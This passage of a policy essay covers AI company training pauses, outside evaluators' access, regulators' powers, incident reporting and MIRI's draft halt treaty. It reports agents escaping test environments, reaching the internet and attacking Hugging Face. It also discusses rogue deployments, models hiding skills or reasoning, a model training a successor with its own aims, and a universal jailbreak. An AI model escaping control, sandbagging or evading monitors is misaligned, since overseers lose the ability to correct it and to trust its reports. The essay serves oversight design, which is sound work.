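Both companies have also stopped work or held back products this year, some of it at real cost.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
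| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August. When OpenAI released Astra, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

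The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive item, because OpenAI gave up a finished product after its own tests produced unfavourable results. A company that cared only about revenue could have released the model with a warning or looked for a more favourable test. But OpenAI decided only against release, and a model kept inside the company can still do harm.

The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI could hardly have ignored so soon after July. OpenAI used the pause well. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's own agents attacked the new defences, escaped from their test environments and in some cases reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI itself then judged the repairs good enough to resume training. METR and Redwood said in October that they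 had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they had reported in its production safeguards.

The pauses were also short. The August and September ones lasted 25 days in total. They did not stop all progress at OpenAI, but even if they had, OpenAI would have lost about one index point of progress, at a rate of 15 points a year.

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one of these that a company says it began without a prior incident or worrying result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must now "slow down enough to navigate it safely". WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000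 security problems in its internal systems.

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months that Amodei thinks separate American companies from Chinese ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of some new frontier models and that Amodei calls the setbacks "costly delays".

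Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that delaying training was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will be able to confirm the new one. The share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors on 26 October. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The writer still accepts that the schedule really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

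Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is very weak evidence of whether investors reward caution. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that the price had fallen below its initial level only a week before.

Anthropic's other new measure allows a more exact comparison. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research and that its successor then takes 90 days to develop. During the wait, researchers have to use the old model and progress runs at half speed:

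| Waiting period | Time to develop the next model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | |
| 14 days | 97 days | 8% |
| 60 days | 120 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 135 days | 50% |

The assumptions are invented, and a doubling with each model is generous. A wait would matter even less if the speed-up were smaller. But the assumptions show how much less Anthropic has accepted alone than it recommends for everyone. UNN attributes the difference to competition and investors.

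The record suggests that companies will give up weeks of progress and occasionally a finished product, especially after a public failure. They have not yet shown that they would stop for a year while a competitor continued. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than finding one model too dangerous, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage, but finds even its best practice "woefully inadequate".

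### Governments see what companies show them

Governments could in principle impose longer pauses than companies will accept alone. But they would need to know what is happening, and so far they have mostly relied on the companies to tell them.

OpenAI set limits even on the outside investigations. METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page analysis of the attack on Hugging Face, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June and the advice to let the test continue fell outside that period, and what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI.

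Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this kind of dependence can lead even an experienced regulator to misjudge risk. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the MAX called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down, and a fault in one sensor could trigger it. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe should have ruled out this design, but Boeing had rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and some of the FAA's engineers did not learn of the change until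 after the first crash.

That crash killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

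The regulator failed twice. Before certification, it missed the danger because it had relied on Boeing's assumption, and better information would have helped. After the first crash, it did not ground the aircraft even though its own estimate of the risk was frightening.

An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of accident data and knew how aircraft work. An AI company's safety case will also depend on an assumption like the one about pilots, such as that staff will understand an alert and act on it within minutes. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the test continue.

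### Expertise and pressure

A government that receives honest data may still lack people who can interpret it. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, recalls American lawmakers who struggled to grasp how social media companies worked. He doubts that a single alarming event would fix this lack of expertise. Once AI is disrupting jobs, security and foreign relations at the same time, governments will face so many alarming events that they may not recognise the important one. Even if they do, they may not have time to hire and train the people they need.

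In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. Officials also hear conflicting demands, which adds to the difficulty.

The White House signed an accord with leading AI companies on 29 September in which the companies promised to police themselves. On the same day, the Associated Press reported, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developing superintelligence. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes and sells AI chips, has said that laboratories would have to shut down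 if their models proved unsafe, but he considers the present fears a distraction.

Other governments have also pursued growth alongside safety. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The British government's AI update of 7 September lists no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's human rights committee called for one comprehensive AI law. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in July 2025 that the world urgently needed to agree on how to balance AI development with security. A month later his government published a plan to spread AI through 90% of key parts of the economy by 2030.

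An official who delays AI can see the lost investment, but the accidents that the delay prevented don't appear in any statistics. A regulator is therefore likely to set the ceiling on AI capability too high in calm periods, which is when Plan A would need it to be most careful. After a disaster, the incentive reverses, and officials may ban harmless things.

Rivalry with other states makes the error harder to correct, because a government has to judge its rival's conduct as well as its own. Suppose a government thinks its own companies have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a slowdown would cut to 6%. It believes that the rival, if it took the lead, would have a 20% chance. If *q* is the probability that slowing down hands the lead to the rival, the risk after a slowdown is

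6% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*.

This is below 10% only if *q* is less than about 29%. But if the rival is no more reckless than the government's own companies, and so also has a risk of 10%, slowing down is safer unless the rival is certain to take the lead. The decision can depend on how reckless the rival is, and much of the advice on that question comes from companies and security agencies with an interest in the answer. Amodei cites the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first as a reason not to stop. He may well be right, but his company would lose a great deal if he were wrong.

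The new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents could help a little, since each side would learn something about the other's failures. But it will carry only what the two governments know and choose to report.

### Errors of excess caution

Companies and governments can also mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of similar size in August, so withholding the model after that gave no protection against misuse.

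The direct harm was small, but the loss of credibility has lasted longer. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's delay in 2026 partly on the grounds that "I have heard this song since 2019". If people remember the early alarms mainly as false, a company or regulator with a real reason to stop will find it harder to persuade them.

Amodei thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 was also premature. According to Ball, Amodei argued that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Amodei was running an AI company then and had an interest in continuing, but his argument agrees with the worry in Plan A about pausing too early. Leicht similarly says that detailed policy proposals for governing superintelligence have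 so far proved mostly inapplicable.

Caution also has everyday drawbacks. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. It is hard to tell whether that was a mistake, because no harm follows either a needless delay or a successful one.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by deciding before a delay what it would expect to see if the danger were real. OpenAI released weaker versions of GPT-2 first and looked for misuse before releasing stronger ones. Its fears were exaggerated, but the staged release allowed it to find that out, and it changed its decision in response to the evidence.

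## What institutions would need before their judgement could be trusted

OpenAI took nine months to learn that its fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated, even though it could look for the evidence itself. A regulator who approves a step in a staged scale-up will depend on evidence that a company holds, and may be unable to reverse a wrong approval. Whether such a regulator deserves trust depends partly on ordinary arrangements, such as who pays the inspectors and which employees they may talk to. Governments can test most of these arrangements before anything dangerous depends on them.

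### Access to the company

Assessors who see only what a company shows them can find mistakes in its reasoning, but they will miss whatever it left out. Most outside testing has also been very short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists examples that lasted from less than a week to two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. In a week, testers can learn something about how a model responds to them, but not how the company trained it or what it has already done on the company's own computers.

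METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have made one that would survive serious countermeasures.

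METR learned much of this through a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When Cotra's team could talk to more of their peers, new considerations came up immediately.

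Any of the companies could also have left the project silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers of the published report therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what is missing.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

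Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture leaves a serious gap, because a model's architecture affects how much it can think without writing anything down. In the spring, all four companies told METR that they did not use designs that let models reason in an unreadable code, but assessors who can't see the architecture have to take a company's word for this. The AI Futures Project points out that AI auditors are useful for inspecting secrets because their memories can be wiped afterwards. If both sides trusted it, an AI auditor could examine the architecture and report only whether it allows hidden reasoning.

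OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms are much narrower:

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
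| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

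HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, on two further gaps. The assessors cannot read employees' Slack messages, and they may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to meet more employees, that the industry has no standard for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but an assessor looking for something like June's advice to let a hacking test continue would want to start with the internal messages.

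Apollo Research secured a valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers.

Assessors with more access also have more material to review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator found that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

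Assessors with deep access also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A government could test whether auditors see enough by hiding faults for them to find, such as a monitor that someone has quietly switched off. It could also estimate how many problems auditors miss by sending in two teams that do not talk to each other. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so its 10 are probably about half of all problems, which makes about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4 undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kind of problem, so the teams should use different methods.

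### Who chooses and pays the assessors

An assessor with full access may still hold back criticism if it needs the company's goodwill. METR, which is unusually open about this, writes that its working relationships with companies influenced which redactions it fought, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Each omission may have been reasonable, but a company's critics would probably have made different choices.

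Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but donors cannot make a company invite it back. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, fits this standard poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but the managers responsible for that client may still feel dependent on it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

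The choice of assessors can change a decision even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a government caps risk at 1% a month and averages three assessors' estimates: 0.3%, 0.9% and 3%. The average is 1.4%, so the company must stop. If the company can replace the most worried assessor with one who estimates 0.9%, the average falls to 0.7% and the company may continue.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to fix this. Factories there hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to have auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and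 the factories polluted less.

An AI regulator could copy most of this scheme by charging developers a levy, assigning the assessors itself and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. The second team would need the same access as the first, which would make these checks much more expensive than repeating a smoke measurement. There are also few qualified assessors, so the same people would keep returning to the same companies.

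American states have begun to deal with parts of the problem. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which is also Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI R&D. Two Californian bills from 2025 concern the auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. But certifiers would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them.

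The best sign of independence is that an assessor criticises a company and keeps its access. In one encouraging case, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But one company's good behaviour cannot replace a rule protecting assessors' access, because the next disagreement may hurt the company more.

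### Expertise in government

Even with excellent outside assessors, officials must be able to recognise a weak assessment. The FAA's reliance on Boeing showed the danger of a regulator leaving too much of the technical work to the company it regulates.

Britain's AI Security Institute probably comes closest to what is needed, but its experience with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that skill is not enough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

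This would not have happened under a simple rule that withholds approval until the government has tested the same version of the model and safeguards that the company will use. If a late repair delays a launch by two weeks, the company bears the delay because its system needed the repair.

Governments also need enough staff to keep some on site at AI companies at all times. Regulators keep resident examiners at large banks and rotate them so that they do not grow too close to the bank. An AI regulator would need a similar arrangement at each frontier company, plus its own computing power and salaries that can compete with the companies' offers.

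Officials could measure their competence instead of assuming it. An outside group could train a model to hide a particular skill, mix it with several models that were not trained to hide anything, and ask the government's evaluators to find it. If the evaluators succeed with last year's models but fail with this year's, officials should not raise the ceiling, whatever the company claims in its latest safety case. Officials could also repeat one central result from every safety case without the company's help. If they can't get the same answer, either the result is wrong or they don't understand it well enough to rely on it.

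### Authority to stop a run and lower a ceiling

An official who recognises the danger must also be able to act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes what this could look like if the American government ran AI development itself. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power to approve or refuse new training runs. Both the technical staff and the leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Developers would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that required a pause, so that a report would not always come too late.

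The same work draws a lesson from CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An equivalent for AI could have taken June's alert at OpenAI past the on-call staff to someone responsible for risk across the whole company.

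Actual governments have much less power:

| Rule | In effect | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
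| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits of AI developers |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor, with no legal force |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. It can appoint independent experts to examine a model, including its source code, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the AI Act gives the Commission no explicit power to halt a training run, and a company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep using it elsewhere, such as in Texas, to build the next one.

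California and New York can punish a developer that breaks its duties, but neither state's law lets an official stop a training run because the model is too capable. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court may eventually order changes, but a lawsuit is too slow to interrupt training.

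A working authority would be able to order a company to stop first and hear its objections afterwards. If the authority had to prove the danger in advance, the company could keep training during the argument. The order should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the authority justifies it to a judge or an independent panel, because a power this broad would otherwise be easy to abuse. To lower a capability ceiling, the authority would need the same power over models already in use, and an agreed list of older models that hospitals, banks and other customers could switch to.

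Unannounced drills would test whether an institution can shut a model down in time. An official orders a stop, and inspectors measure how long it takes until no copy of the model is running. If the safety case relies on a ten-minute shutdown and the drill takes four hours, the safety case is wrong. Drills would not show whether a minister would support the order with billions of dollars at stake. The best evidence of that would be a real order that the company disliked but obeyed.

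### Incident reports and people who speak up

Authorities can act only on incidents they know about, and in 2026 several breaches took months to become known. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

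These limits would have shortened most of the delays, but they start only once the company knows about the incident, so they don't apply to breaches that nobody notices. The Californian law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would count only if it met another condition, such as the model having deceived its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that regulators could learn most from.

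Aviation has a better model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This works partly because NASA, unlike the FAA, cannot punish anyone. Employees of AI companies could report to a similar body, which would look for patterns across companies.

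Employees would need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared searches of their phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals may discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds.

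SB 53 protects employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it doesn't mention outside evaluators. An engineer who happened to notice something alarming and told METR might have no protection under it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them. A representative would argue the employee's case so that the employee can stay anonymous. The paper also recommends protecting anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so makes a catastrophe less likely.

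A healthy reporting system should produce many reports of minor incidents. If a company with thousands of agents reports nothing for six months, its staff are probably afraid to report problems or its monitors are not working. A regulator should check whether the company had already reported the incidents that outsiders discover, because the reporting system has failed if outsiders keep finding unreported ones.

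### Publishing the research

Plan A would make many of these arrangements less important by making frontier research public. Anyone could see training code, designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Companies would still protect model weights and customer data.

Cotra, who is developing the more limited alternative at METR, thinks full publication would be much better. Outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts matter. They could discuss what they saw with anyone from the first day, which would help correct mistakes in a young science. Rules could also be simpler. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, but "too much" is hard to define in a contract. If the training code were public, researchers at rival companies could see what a developer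 was doing, and they have the expertise to understand it and a commercial reason to object.

Planned Obsolescence gives another reason that has little to do with accidents. A company could secretly train a model to serve its own leaders, and governments and armies might then depend on that model. Training such a model would be much harder to do in public.

Full publication would require governments to force some of the world's most valuable companies to give away most of their intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project considers full publication less attractive for the United States to do alone than as part of an international deal, but adds that this depends on how much Chinese companies would steal anyway.

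Its domestic proposal is limited to safety research, but a company that must publish its safety experiments may avoid running them on its best models and code, which would make the results less useful. The project would therefore allow some redactions, which auditors with access to the full records would approve case by case.

For now, governments could require companies to publish what an outsider needs to challenge a safety case: the argument, the test methods, failed tests, incidents and a list of what the assessors could not see. Little of this would help a competitor build a stronger model. But these disclosures would not reveal a danger that nobody inside the company had thought to look for, which is Cotra's main reason for wanting more.

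### Scoring the assessors

A weather forecaster who gives a percentage chance of rain each day soon has a record that anyone can check. Risk assessors could have one too if they gave numbers, but so far they mostly don't. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report contains no numerical estimates, which its proposed limit on monthly risk would require.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If agents break out of their test environment in 3 of 10 similar training runs, an assessor who said 30% each time scores 0.21 on average, and one who said 10% each time scores 0.25.

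This method fails for loss of control, the event that matters most. Suppose one assessor puts the risk at 1% per company per month and another puts it at 0.1%. Each month without a loss of control favours the optimist only very slightly. It would take about 331 such company-months, or more than nine years with three companies, for the evidence to favour the optimist by 20 to 1. If the pessimist were right, there would be a more than 96% chance of losing control before then.

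Frequent events provide a record much sooner. If the true chance of a breakout is 30%, about 20 training runs should be enough for the same 20-to-1 evidence against an assessor who keeps saying 10%. Before each step, assessors could forecast:

- how the next model will score on agreed tests
- how often attack teams will get past the monitors
- how many serious alerts staff will miss
- whether a repair will survive a month of further attacks.

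A good record on these questions does not prove that someone can estimate the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe may come from a mechanism that causes no small failures first. A bad record is more informative, since an assessor who is regularly surprised by ordinary breakouts should not assure a government that the chance of a catastrophic one is 0.1%.

Warnings also affect outcomes. If an assessor predicts a breach and the company stops the run, no breach occurs and the forecast looks wrong. Assessors should therefore make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a breach if training continues unchanged, and the regulator should leave out cases where the company changed its plans when scoring forecasts. Where it is safe, attack teams can test the prediction on a sealed copy of the system.

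A regulator that takes a weighted average of several assessors' estimates could give more weight to assessors with better records, but it should still read the assessments that differ most from the rest. In the Castle Bravo case, the other assessors would have outvoted a physicist who correctly suspected that lithium-7 would add to the yield.

### Rules or judgement

All these requirements are expensive, so a government might prefer a rule that takes less judgement to apply. It could require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to published safety research, which auditors could check mostly by counting. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the customer share, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

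A rule like this treats every company alike, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes or favour one it likes. Officials could take bribes to overlook a violation, but whether the chips served customers is a fairly clear fact for investigators to establish.

Compute shares are only loosely related to danger. Suppose a company catches its model trying to train a successor with the model's own aims. Slowing the company's research would help a little, but the company should withdraw the model and find out what went wrong. Unlike a rule on compute shares, a limit on assessed risk gives the company a reason to do that.

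But the assessment is an opinion. The AI Futures Project, which prefers this approach, concedes that it is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence". An assessor who wanted to help a friendly company could give it 0.8% instead of 1.2%, and nobody could prove bias. The project also worries that a poor version could replace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate.

Whether assessors do better than a fixed rule depends on how likely they are to be captured by a company or government. As an invented example, suppose the rule stops 60% of dangerous projects, honest and competent assessors stop 90%, and captured assessors stop none. On average, assessors then stop more projects than the rule only if the chance of capture is below one in three. At a 20% chance of capture, they stop 72% on average. If either the rule or the assessors can stop a project, and they fail independently,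 together they stop about 89% at that same chance of capture.

This favours combining a fixed maximum with expert judgement that can make the limits stricter but never looser. A government would set the maximum for compute or capability, and assessors could stop a company before it reached that level. Even if the assessors were corrupt, the arrangement would be no worse than the maximum alone. However, some safe projects that exceeded the maximum would have to wait, and governments would lose some of the flexibility that makes risk assessment attractive. Governments could occasionally raise the maximum through a slower public process as the assessors built up a track record.

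A malicious government could still use strict assessments to ruin a company it disliked. To make this harder, the same assessors should judge every company and publish their reasons, and companies should be able to appeal to an independent body. No arrangement will work for long if the government wants to break it. In that case, a fixed rule is easier for outsiders to defend because they can see when it has been broken.

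### A checklist for the next step

Before a regulator raises the ceiling, outsiders should be able to confirm that:

- The assessors tested the exact model and safeguards that the company will use, and have published a list of what they could not see.
- Someone other than the company chose and paid them, and assessors who criticised a company in the past still have access.
- In the latest exercise, auditors found nearly all the hidden faults, and two separate teams' results suggest that few real ones remain.
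- Government evaluators repeated a central result of the safety case and identified a current model that someone had trained to underperform.
- A named official can stop training without the company's consent, and did so in an unannounced drill within the time the safety case assumes.
- Companies have a tested way to return to older models if the ceiling falls.
- Employees report near misses regularly, and outsiders rarely discover incidents that the company had not reported.
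- The assessors gave numerical forecasts before the last step, published their scores and explained their surprises.
- The new ceiling stays within a fixed limit that neither the company nor the assessors can change.

If the regulator cannot show one of these, the ceiling should stay where it is until it can.

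## Whether to scale up in stages or halt

Advocates of a full halt doubt that regulators could ever confirm all this for AI near the maximum controllable level, so they want governments to stop development before it gets that close.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

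### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation some companies had already used to train models by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

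Nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, unless the building was monitored. Governments would also ban research into better general-purpose algorithms, because these would let developers make stronger AI with the same chips. The MIRI researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

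The treaty has to cover the whole world. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

MIRI still expects people to build superintelligence one day. The conditions for lifting the halt might include a several-year record of researchers solving alignment problems, broad agreement that their methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development.

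### Uncertainty about the limit

Scher and colleagues want to halt now partly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Tests from 2026 support their argument, since a single scoring choice could change a model's measured time horizon more than twentyfold.

But a regulator could respond to uncertainty about the maximum controllable level with a wider safety margin instead of a halt. A halt would require a numerical limit too, and the MIRI researchers admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous. Like any fixed cap on computation, theirs would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved. However, it is low enough to leave room for large errors, provided that the ban on research works.

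That advantage shrinks with delay. The treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Once such AI exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train it, which the MIRI researchers call more invasive. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's shorter research tasks without help, so a halt that began in 2027 might need controls on use from the start.

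### AI that does safety research

Plan A depends on AI to do most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that this will work, because early human-level AI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger AI would be more dangerous. Developers would also need either an AI that honestly wants to help or a way to get good work out of one that does not, and the researchers consider both unlikely.

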